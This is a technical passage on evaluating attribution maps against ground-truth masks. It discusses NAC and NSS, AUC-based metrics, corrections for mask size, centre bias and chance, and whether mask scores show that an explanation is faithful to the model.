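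When the separation is already large, NAC can distinguish between two good methods better than AUC-ROC can. Between d = 3 and d = 4, AUC-ROC is already close to 1 and can barely increase, while NAC at a mask share of 0.2 rises from 1.54 to 1.70.

Readers can also use the table to roughly check a published pair of scores. For a mask share of 0.2 and an AUC-ROC of 0.92, the normal model predicts a NAC of about 1.25. A NAC of 0.4 with the same AUC-ROC would suggest that a few extreme values dominate the maps, as in maps B and C. A NAC somewhat below the prediction is not unusual, because real attributions often have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

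### Disagreements in recent studies

Two studies from 2026 found that the pointing game and the share of attribution inside the mask favour different methods. *Playing the Network Backward* proposed an attribution method called the Routing Game and tested it on photographs with object masks. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested a method also called READ on networks that classify video, and scored its maps against boxes around hands and objects in 300 clips.

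| Study | Attribution method | Pointing game | Share of attribution inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Playing the Network Backward* | KernelSHAP | 0.961 | 0.565 |
| | Routing Game | 0.825 | 0.711 |
| Trędowicz and colleagues | MambaLRP | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| | READ | 0.81 | 0.86 |

In the first study, KernelSHAP led the pointing game mostly because of ties. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and gives all the pixels in a patch the same value. The study first counted a hit if any pixel of the highest-valued patch lay inside the mask, even if most of the patch lay outside. When the researchers instead picked one pixel from that patch at random, KernelSHAP fell below a variant of the Routing Game that had scored 0.855. Ties do not explain KernelSHAP's lower share of attribution inside the mask.

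The video study has no such problem with patches, and the two methods ranked in the same order for all three network sizes that Trędowicz and colleagues tested. MambaLRP more often puts its highest value on a hand or object, but it also spreads more attribution elsewhere. READ weakens places where the contributions of different layers cancel out, which makes its maps sparse. On this dataset, half of READ's total absolute attribution lay in 1.9% of the locations, compared with 6.6% for MambaLRP. Removing weak background attribution is like turning map D back into map A, which increases the share inside the mask without moving the peak. The boxes are also large enough that random maps had 49% of their attribution inside them, so both methods' shares are less impressive than they look.

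The same study contains a milder version of map C. Trędowicz and colleagues also tested whether the methods could find the right moment in videos of procedures such as opening a bottle of champagne. For the smallest network, MambaLRP's highest-scoring frame fell within the annotated step in 50.3% of clips, the same as for random scores. Yet 56.5% of its positive attribution lay within the step, compared with 50.1% for random scores. MambaLRP tends to give the first frame the highest score whatever the video shows. In another dataset it did so in 67% of clips, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring frame, so one inflated score can make it fail even when, as here, the remaining frames contain some useful information.

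Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used rank accuracy as one of two metrics in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They applied five attribution methods to 11 image classifiers and found that larger models did not reliably have better explanations.

| Dataset | Average mask share | Rank accuracy across models and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with COVID-19 infection | 18.1% | 0.20–0.38 |
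| Photographs of cats and dogs | 29.7% | 0.29–0.46 |
| Chest X-rays with pneumothorax | 1.4% | 0.01–0.03 |

A random map's expected rank accuracy equals the fraction of the image that the mask covers, so the near-zero scores for pneumothorax and some of the scores for pets are roughly at chance.

Their second metric, Dual-Polarity Precision, is a variant of mass accuracy that keeps the signs of the attributions. It averages the share of positive attribution inside the mask and the share of negative attribution outside it. Cedro and Chlebus point out that rank accuracy is robust to a few very large values in the background, as in map C, whereas their metric accumulates background noise.

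On the COVID-19 images, plain gradients had a rank accuracy of 0.25 to 0.30, above the 0.18 expected by chance, but a Dual-Polarity Precision of almost exactly 0.5, the baseline for signed maps. Large positive and negative values side by side in the infected area could produce this pattern. If all the attribution were inside the mask and half of it were negative, the share of positive attribution inside the mask would be 1 and the share of negative attribution outside it would be 0, which average to 0.5. Signed NAC would be 0 because the positive and negative values would cancel. Rank accuracy would still be above chance because the large positive values would be among the highest in the map. This is another reason to take the absolute values of gradients before using NAC or mass accuracy.

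The metric is also hard to interpret for Grad-CAM, whose maps have no negative values. A positive map unrelated to the image would have about 29.7% of its attribution inside the mask and so would score about 0.15. Grad-CAM's scores on the pet photographs range from 0.16 to 0.23, so the lowest are barely above that level. Cedro and Chlebus describe these scores as clearly higher than the baseline, but they give 0 as the baseline for such maps.

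### Choosing by the question

| Question about the map | Metric |
|---|---|
| Do locations in the mask usually rank above those outside? | AUC-ROC |
| How clean are the top-ranked locations as more and more of the mask is found? | AUC-PR |
| If the map could mark only as many locations as the mask contains, how many would be right? | Relevance rank accuracy |
| Is the strongest attribution in the mask? | Pointing game |
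| How much of the total attribution is in the mask? | Relevance mass accuracy |
| How far is the average attribution in the mask above the map's average, relative to the map's spread? | NAC |

For most comparisons of attribution methods, NAC and AUC-ROC make a useful pair because only NAC depends on the spacing of the values. Mass accuracy is worth adding if the attributions are non-negative and have a meaningful zero, since NAC and AUC-ROC don't detect low, uniform attribution across the background.

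## Allowing for mask size, position and chance

Two attribution maps with the same NAC can differ greatly in quality, because the score also depends on the size of the mask, where objects tend to lie, and chance. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* used series of 150 steps in which the feature lasted 30 steps in one class and 60 in the other. The mask therefore covers 20% of the series in the first class and 40% in the second, so a perfect map would have a NAC of 2.00 in the first and 1.22 in the second. Judged by raw scores, a method that produced perfect maps for both classes would seem to explain the first much better. A method that scored 1.20 in both classes would have reached 60% of the maximum in the first and 98% in the second.

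### Correcting for mask size

The simplest correction is to divide each score by its ceiling, √((1 − p)/p). This returns the Pearson correlation between map and mask, which is 1 for a perfect map whatever the size of the mask. The division has to come before averaging over samples, since small masks otherwise dominate the mean. Suppose two methods explain the same two images, one with a tiny object and one with a large one:

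| | Mask share 1% | Mask share 40% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, NAC | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| Method B, NAC | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Method A, correlation | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Method B, correlation | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Method A has the higher mean NAC only because the ceiling on the first image is 9.95, which leaves room for a large lead.

However, the correlation has its own dependence on mask size. The normal model from the previous section shows this. In that model the attributions inside the mask are on average one standard deviation higher than those outside, for both mask shares:

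| Score | Mask share 0.2 | Mask share 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| NAC | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Correlation (NAC divided by its ceiling) | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Adjusted AUC-PR | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.76 | 0.76 |

As the mask share grows from 0.2 to 0.4, NAC falls and the correlation rises. Dividing by the ceiling therefore makes perfect maps comparable, but it overcorrects for ordinary ones and makes scores on very small masks look poor. At a mask share of 1%, the same separation gives a correlation of only 0.10.

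Another option is to compare scores only between masks of equal size. This keeps NAC in its original units and needs no formula, but it leaves fewer samples in each comparison. It is also impossible if the class determines the size, as with the windows of 30 and 60 steps. Photographs rarely have masks of equal size, so a user has to group them by similar mask size. The groups must be narrow, because the ceiling falls from 2.38 to 1.73 as the mask share rises from 15% to 25%.

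It is also possible to leave NAC as it is and report an AUC beside it. Because the feature lengths varied, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* adjusted AUC-PR for prevalence, which is another name for the mask share:

adjusted AUC-PR = (AUC-PR − p) / (1 − p)

A random map then scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. xaitimesynth applies this formula if the user sets `normalize=True`, but has no such option for NAC. The option removes the effect of prevalence from AUC-PR only at the two ends of the scale, as the table shows, although Baer describes it as removing the effect from both AUC scores. Prevalence does not affect AUC-ROC, so there the option only rescales the score so that chance becomes 0. Plain AUC-ROC is therefore the better score to report alongside NAC when mask sizes vary, but it uses only the order of the attributions.

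Users who want to keep the size of the values can divide the gap between the two regions by the spread within them:

d = NAC / [(1 − p)√(1 − r²)]

Here r is the correlation. The formula gives 1 in both columns of the table. Like the contrast-to-noise ratio, its value grows without limit as a map approaches a perfect match, so a few nearly perfect maps can dominate an average.

### Testing the rule that scores above 1 are good

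Wang and Vallejo, who take NSS scores above 1.0 as a sign of meaningful alignment, add that agreement between human viewers typically gives scores of 1 to 3, and that NSS has no fixed upper bound. But their thresholded gaze maps are binary masks, so their scores have a ceiling. A score of exactly 1.0 corresponds to a very different correlation depending on how much of the image the mask covers:

| Mask share | 1% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
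|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation at a score of 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Once the mask covers half the image, no map can score above 1.0, so a rule that requires a score above 1.0 would reject even a perfect prediction. If the mask covers only 1% of the image, the same rule would accept a map that has little in common with the mask.

Wang and Vallejo do not report what share of each image its mask covers. The highest score for GPT-4o, 1.74, shows that the mask on that image covered at most 25% of it, because a larger mask would have made a score that high impossible. The other 32 images scored lower, so their masks could have been larger.

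The cut-off at 1.0 also passes Gemini Flash, which averaged 1.01, and fails GPT-4o, which averaged 0.99. The difference of 0.02 is negligible because each model's scores had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 across the images.

A map can also score close to 1.0 without any information about the image. Wang and Vallejo prompted the models to favour the centre slightly when nothing near the edges stood out. People tend to look at the centre too, so part of the agreement may come from this instruction. Scoring a map that always favours the centre on the same 33 images would test this.

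### Baselines for position

Bylinskii and colleagues computed such baselines for their 300 photographs. The scores appeared earlier, but how they made the maps matters for anyone who wants to copy the method:

| Baseline | How they made the map | Mean NSS |
|---|---|---|
| Another image | The blurred fixations from a randomly chosen other image | 0.49 |
| Centre | A smooth blob in the middle, stretched to the shape of the image | 0.92 |
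| One observer | One person's blurred fixations, used to predict everyone else's | 1.65 |
| Estimated limit | Extrapolation to infinitely many observers | 3.29 |

The limit was estimated by using one group's fixations to predict those of another group of the same size, increasing the group size from 1 to 19 people, and fitting a curve to the scores. The limit's 95% confidence interval is 3.08 to 3.50.

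The centre map scores 0.92 because photographers usually put their subject in the middle and viewers tend to look there. Fixations from another image share this tendency but also cluster around objects that are absent from the image being tested, which probably explains their lower score. One observer gets half of the way to the limit when measured from 0, but only (1.65 − 0.92)/(3.29 − 0.92), or 31%, of the way when measured from the centre map. Wilming and colleagues recommend reporting any model's score with a lower bound based on viewing habits that do not depend on the image and an upper bound based on agreement between people.

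Researchers disagree about whether to remove the centre's advantage from the score itself. Borji, Tavakoli and colleagues, in *Analysis of scores, datasets, and models in visual saliency prediction* (2013), compared 32 models and found that a central blob beat almost all of them on NSS, correlation and AUC-ROC. They advised against all three metrics and used shuffled AUC, which compares the points people fixated in an image with points fixated in other images, rather than with random points. The blob scored close to 0.5 on shuffled AUC, which is chance. Bylinskii and colleagues object that looking at the centre is a real part of human behaviour, and that shuffled AUC penalises models for predicting it correctly.

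The case for a correction is stronger for attribution maps, because the reasons for a classifier's output have to come from the image. Objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, so a method that always highlights the middle can get a fairly high NAC. One check is to score each map against other images' masks as well as its own image's mask. If a method averages 0.9 on the right masks and 0.6 on the wrong ones, only 0.3 of its score depends on the image. When the masks differ in size, correlations are safer than NAC for this comparison.

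Synthetic data with randomly placed windows avoids most of this problem, but not all. In a series of 100 steps, a window of 20 steps has 81 possible positions. Step 50 lies in 20 of these windows, while step 1 lies in only one. A fixed map whose value at each step is the number of windows containing it would average a NAC of 0.36 over the 81 positions, even though it doesn't depend on the series. No other fixed map can average more, which follows from Kümmerer and colleagues' result on the best map for NSS.

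### Radiologists' gaze

A study of chest X-rays shows how much correcting for position can change the findings. In *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) used 91 X-rays that five radiologists had each examined while dictating a report. They trained neural networks to detect abnormalities. Some of the networks had attention gates, which are extra components that weight different parts of the image. They then compared the networks' Grad-CAM maps with the average gaze of four radiologists at a time.

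Their main score was the correlation between the two maps. For comparison, they also scored the remaining radiologist's gaze as an upper bound and a plain outline of the lungs as a lower bound. The gaze scored 0.632 and the outline 0.637. Since an outline with no information about disease matched the four radiologists as well as a fifth radiologist did, the raw correlation was useless for judging explanations.

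Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues therefore averaged the gaze over all the X-rays, after aligning the lungs and hearts, and subtracted each map's similarity to this average:

corrected score = correlation with the radiologists' gaze − correlation with the average gaze

They based this formula on an earlier version of NSS with the same kind of correction. A positive score means the map resembles the gaze on that X-ray more than it resembles the usual pattern.

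| Map | Raw correlation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze of one radiologist | 0.632 | 0.028 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 |
| Grad-CAM, network without attention gates | 0.437 | −0.067 |
| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 |

The correction separated the scores of the lung outline and the radiologist, and reversed the ranking of the two networks. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that, once the score allows for centre bias, explanations can match radiologists' gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does.

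That conclusion needs care because the radiologist's corrected score is barely above 0. A map of random noise would have a correlation of about 0 with both gaze maps, so its corrected score would also be about 0, which is higher than the score of the network without gates and not far below the radiologist's. On shuffled AUC, the radiologist scored 0.558 and the network with gates 0.529, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The correction works well for exposing a map that only follows habit, but less well for showing that a map is good, because it also removes most of what the radiologists have in common. On the 17 X-rays that most of the radiologists considered normal, the radiologist's corrected score was −0.056, compared with 0.048 on the 74 abnormal ones.

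### How much scores vary by chance

A map unrelated to the mask has an expected NAC of 0, but individual maps will score above or below 0 by chance. The size of this variation is easy to calculate if the mask consists of K locations drawn at random from N.

The z-scores of the whole map have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Because they add up to 0, drawing a high one leaves slightly lower ones for the next draw, and the covariance between any two draws is −1/(N − 1). The sum of K draws has K variances and K(K − 1) covariances, so its variance is

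K − K(K − 1)/(N − 1) = K(N − K)/(N − 1)

NAC is this sum divided by K. Dividing the variance by K² and taking the square root gives the standard error:

standard error = √[(N − K) / (K(N − 1))]

For 20 locations out of 100, the standard error is √(80/1,980), or 0.20. It also equals the ceiling divided by √(N − 1), here 2/√99. Measured this way, a NAC of 0.5 is two and a half standard errors above chance, which looks like solid evidence.

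However, the formula treats the 20 locations as independent, which they rarely are when the mask is contiguous and the map is smooth. Suppose the map consists of 20 blocks of five equal values and the mask covers four whole blocks chosen at random. The score then averages four independent values instead of 20, and the standard error is √(16/76), or 0.46. If the map consists of five blocks of 20 equal values and the mask covers one block, the standard error is 1.00.

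The problem is even clearer with images. For a mask share of 0.2, the formula gives a standard error of 0.018 on a map of 112 by 112 pixels. Enlarging the map to 224 by 224 pixels halves the standard error to 0.009 without adding any information.

Researchers who compare brain maps face the same problem. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation* (2025) explains that similarity between neighbouring places reduces the number of independent observations and so produces false associations. *Transcriptional and cellular signatures of cortical morphometric remodelling in chronic pain* rejects the common practice of counting every brain region as a separate sample, because the number of regions is arbitrary and neighbouring regions resemble each other. A common solution is the spin test, which projects the brain's surface onto a sphere and rotates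 one map against the other. The rotation keeps neighbours together but breaks any real match between the maps. *Transcriptional cartography integrates multiscale biology of the human cortex* (2024) recalculated the score after each of 1,000 rotations to see what scores chance could produce.

### Sliding the window

For a time series, the equivalent is to keep the attribution map fixed and slide the mask along it. With a window of 20 steps in a series of 100, the steps are:

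1. Compute the NAC for each of the 81 possible positions of the window.
2. Count the positions that score at least as high as the true one, including the true one itself.
3. Divide the count by 81 to get the p-value, which is the probability of ranking at least this high by luck.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/81, or 0.012, when the true window scores higher than all the others.

Suppose the attribution is 1 on steps 41 to 60 and 0 everywhere else. The result depends on how far the true window is from this block:

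| Distance in steps | NAC | Positions scoring at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1.88 | 3 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 5 | 0.062 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 11 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.26 |

A window five steps away has a NAC almost seven times the standard error of 0.20, but more than one in eight positions have a NAC at least as high. Over all 81 positions, this map's NAC has a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.81, four times what the formula predicts.

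For a single series, only a nearly exact match gets a p-value below 0.05, but the test is much more powerful over a whole dataset. To test a mean score, it picks a random position for the window in every series, averages the resulting scores, and repeats this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as high as the real mean, counting the real one as an extra repetition. If 50 series all had maps like the one above, the chance averages would centre on 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.11. A mean NAC of 0.25 would be unremarkable, although the formula for independent locations would place it almost nine standard errors above 0.

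The comparison is fair only if the true window was equally likely to be at any of the positions. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* meets this condition by placing its windows at random. In photographs, objects are usually near the middle, so sliding a mask into the corners would make any method that favours the centre look good. Swapping masks between images is the better test for photographs.

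### What to report with a mean score

A mean NAC is hard to interpret without the number of samples, their mask shares and the standard deviation of the scores. The mean correlation shows how close the maps come to matching the masks perfectly, and AUC-ROC can be compared across datasets whose masks differ in size. Scoring the same maps against moved or swapped masks shows how much of the result comes from position and chance. Two methods are best compared by subtracting their scores sample by sample and reporting the mean and spread of the differences, since both methods are then scored against the same masks.

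For a synthetic dataset, a complete result could read: "Mean NAC was 1.10 over 50 series (standard deviation 0.60). The mask share was 0.20 in every series, so the ceiling was 2.00. Mean correlation was 0.55 and mean AUC-ROC was 0.88. Mean NAC on randomly placed windows was 0.12, and none of 10,000 random placements reached 1.10."

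## What a high or low score says about an explanation

A high NAC means that a map's large attributions fall inside the mask. The conclusion this supports about the explanation depends on what the mask marks. People use mask scores to support three claims: that the attribution falls where people look or would expect it to fall, that it falls where the information about the class lies, and that it falls on what the model used.

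### Masks and the claims they can test

Researchers call an explanation's agreement with human expectations plausibility, and its agreement with the model's behaviour faithfulness or fidelity. In *Saliency-Bench*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) score the two separately on eight sets of annotated images. They want a cancer classifier to rely on the lesion, not on an artefact in the scan. If it relies on the artefact, a faithful map will not be plausible.

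| Mask | Claim it tests directly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded gaze | The attribution falls where people look | Whether the model used those places |
| Outline or box drawn by a person | The attribution falls where people expect it to | Whether the model used the object or its surroundings |
| Feature planted in synthetic data | The attribution falls where the class information lies | Whether the model used all of the feature, or something else |
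| Parts whose removal changes the model's output | The attribution falls on what the model used | Whether the way of removing them distorted the result |

A method can score low on NSS against gaze and still do well on a test of faithfulness to the model. Ayyar and colleagues classify NSS against gaze as a measure of plausibility and test faithfulness separately. One faithfulness test deletes parts of the image in order of attribution, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and compares the effects on the model. On SALICON, AttnLRP had the lowest NSS of the seven methods, at −0.05. On the deletion test it scored 0.26, second to RFEM-Class at 0.30, and the other five scored below 0.08.

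A map can get a low plausibility score even when the model used good evidence. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a paper on explaining models that answer questions about images, describes correct answers whose maps had negative agreement with human attention. In one case, people looked at the players, while the map highlighted the court's surface and lines, which also revealed the answer.

Sarpong and Commey point out the opposite error, where a map overlaps a box perfectly even though the model relied on features outside it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, show how training can push maps in that direction. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner, that often matched the type of clothing. They then used outlines of the clothing to train networks in several ways. Training that pushed attributions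 into the outline raised the share of attribution there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on test images where the shortcut was random. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised this accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less. A mask score is therefore weak evidence about a model trained to match the masks.

### The argument for planted features

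Synthetic masks mark where the class information lies, but researchers usually want to know what the model used. Baer assumes that if the planted feature is the only information that distinguishes the classes, a model that classifies accurately probably relies on it. A faithful map should then highlight that feature. Accuracy matters because a model that guesses need not rely on anything.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) shows how accurate a model must be to establish that it uses an added feature, with watermarks on X-rays as the example. A cancer classifier could ignore the watermark because the X-ray already contains signs of disease. The method therefore weakens the link between those signs and the labels by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. It then adds a watermark that matches the new label. Without the watermark,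 no model's expected accuracy can exceed the larger of r and 1 − r.

If r is 0.5, accuracy without the watermark can't exceed 50%, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark. If r is 0.7, the limit is 70%, so removing the watermark must change the answer of a model with 90% accuracy on at least 20% of the images. In the second case the signs of disease still carry some information, so a mask of the watermark alone would be incomplete.

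### Shortcuts left by the generating process

The argument fails if the data contain a clue that the researcher didn't intend, and even routine preprocessing can create one. For example, a dataset might have series of 150 steps, with background noise that has a standard deviation of 1 and a level shift that lasts 60 steps. The shift has a height of 1 in one class and 2 in the other, so the standard deviation of a whole series is about 1.11 in the first class and 1.40 in the second. Standardising each series separately gives the noise outside the shift a standard deviation of about 0.90 in the first class and 0.71 in the second. A model could then use steps that the mask marks as irrelevant to partly distinguish the classes. Scaling every series by the same constants avoids this.

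A direct test for any shortcut is to hide the planted feature and see whether the model still does better than chance. Dembinsky and colleagues did this in both directions and subtracted the results:

foreground preference = accuracy with only the clothing visible − accuracy with only the shortcut visible

With the coloured square, an ordinary network had a negative preference even when the square matched the label in only half of the training images. A map that highlighted the square would have been faithful to this network. If such a map marks a square covering 4 of 100 locations and the mask covers 20 others, its NAC is −0.20, so an accurate explanation would get a low score.

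### A mask that takes no account of the model

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) objects to fixed masks in general. Its principle of model relativism holds that a score should not prefer the same explanation for every model. Yet image explanations often get credit for selecting the "correct" region whether or not the model used it. Baer summarises the objection as saying that fixed masks fail to reflect the decision boundary the model learned. The objection applies even to highly accurate models because, as *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) notes, many equally good models can detect the same object from different pixels.

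NAC can give the highest score to a map that does not describe how a network recognises a shape. If one network recognises the shape from its left half and another from its right half, a map that marks the whole shape gets the highest score for both.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues propose AXE, a score that needs no mask. It takes the features with the highest attributions, finds the data points with the most similar values on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for those neighbours predict its output for the case being explained. They tested AXE on models built to discriminate by a protected attribute, such as gender, while causing explanation methods to attribute the output to other features. AXE rated the true explanation higher in all 10 comparisons, whereas two scores based on altering the input did so in 7 and 3. The data were tabular, so each column meant the same thing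 in every row. In a series with a randomly placed feature, step 40 may be background in one sample and part of the feature in the next, so AXE cannot be applied directly.

There are two better replies for images and time series. One is to build the network as well as the data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) first trained a network on images with planted objects in the centre and at the edge. It reached 100% accuracy on the training data but ignored the objects in the centre. They then set a network's weights by hand so that it counted the pixels of each colour and named the most common one. Every coloured pixel in a patch matters to this network, and all pixels of the same colour matter equally. NAC gives higher scores to maps that fill the mask evenly, which is correct here provided the mask covers only the colour being explained, since pixels of other colours are evidence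 against it. An attribution method that fails on this network is unreliable, but one that succeeds may still fail on trained networks.

The other reply is to derive the mask from the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use drawings of birds made of six parts, such as the beak and tail, and record how far the model's output falls when they remove each part. The training data include birds with missing parts, so these images resemble ones the model was trained on. For time series, they trace the bird's outline and record its distance from the centre, so each part becomes a stretch of the series. Their time-series model had an F1 score, a measure of classification quality, of only 0.63. This low score does not invalidate the reference, which records what the model responds to even when its classification is wrong. But if the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the bird, removing either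 one may not change the output, and both would look unimportant.

### Models that need only part of the feature

A planted feature is often larger than necessary for the right prediction. Researchers who explain models of graphs (networks of connected points) often plant a "house", which is a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone also led to the right prediction in nearly all cases. It recommends searching for the most compact part that preserves the prediction and using that as the reference.

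A model may detect a level shift by its two edges and ignore the flat stretch between them. A map that marks only the steps near the edges would describe such a model well but could get a low NAC. With a window of 60 steps out of 150, the highest possible NAC is 1.22. A map that marks only the first three and last three steps of the window scores 0.31, although all of its attribution is inside. If it also marks the three steps just outside each edge, its score falls to 0.07, which is close to chance.

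Replacing the window with a mask of the edges would correct the score, but the researcher has to choose the new mask by testing the model, because drawing it around whatever the map highlights would guarantee a high score.

### When mask scores and perturbation scores disagree

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer et al.) compares the two main ways of testing explanations: a mask score, which is AUC-PR adjusted for mask size, and a perturbation score, which measures how the model responds when its input changes.

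They built eight two-class datasets from series of 150 steps. Four kinds of feature (a level shift, a smooth pulse, a sine wave and a rising trend) each appeared in two versions. In the amplitude version, the feature lasted 60 steps in both classes but was twice as strong in class 1. In the length version, the strength was the same but the feature lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. Each dataset had 1,000 series for training and 300 for testing. They trained two neural networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, and explained them with gradients, integrated gradients and feature occlusion. Accuracy was at least 90%, except for InceptionTime on the amplitude version of the pulse, where it was 72%, so the argument from accuracy is weakest in that case.

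For the perturbation score, they replaced steps one at a time with zeros or random noise, as many steps as the feature had. They did this once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up:

degradation score = average confidence when the lowest go first − average confidence when the highest go first

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is positive if the model's confidence falls more when the steps with high attributions are removed first, as it should if the explanation is faithful.

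The next table gives the adjusted AUC-PR, averaged over the two architectures and three attribution methods.

| Feature | Amplitude: class 0 | Amplitude: class 1 | Length: class 0 | Length: class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Pulse | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Sine wave | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Trend | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Class 1 scored higher in seven of the eight datasets, whereas the degradation score favoured class 0 in six. Across observations within each class, the two scores were only weakly correlated. The rank correlations ranged from −0.18, for class 0 of the amplitude version of the sine wave, to 0.29, for class 1 of the length version.

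Some of the class differences in the length datasets probably come from mask size, because the adjustment does not fully remove its effect. In the normal model used earlier, the adjusted score rises by 0.13 when the mask share increases from 0.2 to 0.4, even though the separation between feature and background stays the same. That rise is as large as the class difference for the sine wave in the length version. The amplitude datasets do not have this problem, because both classes have masks of the same size.

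Level shifts scored low on both measures. The researchers think the attribution methods focused on the moments of change, which cover little of the window. They acknowledge that their evaluation assumes a good map covers the whole feature, and that a model may legitimately use only part of it.

The study did not compute NAC, so any conclusions about it from these results are tentative. NAC uses the same masks and rests on the same assumption about what the model relies on, so we have no reason to expect it to agree much better with perturbation scores. In the amplitude datasets, class 1 would probably score higher on NAC too, unless a few extreme attributions dominated the maps. In the length datasets, mask size would shift NAC in favour of class 0, which could then score higher even if the explanations were equally good.

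The disagreement also does not show that the masks were wrong, since perturbation scores have their own problems. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes published definitions of faithfulness that favour opposite explanations of the same output. Rawal, Fu and colleagues found that random attributions did particularly well on two common perturbation scores. Mask-based and perturbation scores do not always conflict. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) reports strong positive correlations between them on three graph datasets.

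### Finding the cause of a low score

A low NAC has four likely causes:

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses other evidence | Show it only the masked region, then only the rest | It does well on the rest and poorly on the region |
| The mask is wrong or too large | Remove parts of the masked region, separately and together | Removing some parts never changes the output |
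| The map is uneven but correct | Compare NAC with mass accuracy, then remove the highest attributions | Mass accuracy is high and the output changes sharply |
| The attribution method is poor | Randomise the model's weights, or try the method on a network with known features | The map barely changes, or misses the known features |

The first two checks are the best place to start because they don't involve the attribution map. *GInX-Eval* (2023) applied a similar test to the reference explanations of graph datasets. Only the planted connections contained the information that the model needed. If a mask fails such a test, no score based on it can show whether an explanation is faithful.

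The way a tester removes a region can distort the result. A black rectangle may change the output simply because the model's training images contained none. A realistic fill can also cause problems. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) explains that, for classifiers that detect AI-generated pictures, repainting a region with an image generator adds the traces that the classifier detects. It is safer to try two kinds of replacement and trust the result only if both agree.

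If the model does use the masked region, a low score may only mean that the map is uneven. The first level-shift map above has a NAC of 0.31 but a mass accuracy of 1. AUC-ROC would not help much there. It would be only 0.55, because most of the window ties with the background at zero. If the attribution is signed, positive and negative values can also cancel and lower the score, so it is worth repeating the comparison with absolute values.

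Randomising the weights tests whether the map depends on what the model has learned. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) cites tests of this kind in which some methods were partly independent of the model's parameters. Such methods may respond mainly to edges and textures in the image. If the map stays the same after randomisation, it does not explain the model. Since a map that changes may still be wrong, a network with hand-set weights is the stronger check, because the right answer is known.

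The same checks apply to a high score. If the model still does well with the masked region hidden, it can use evidence outside the mask, and a map that lies entirely inside the mask may omit that evidence. If the map also changes little when the model's weights are randomised, its high score probably reflects the object's shape rather than the evidence the model uses.
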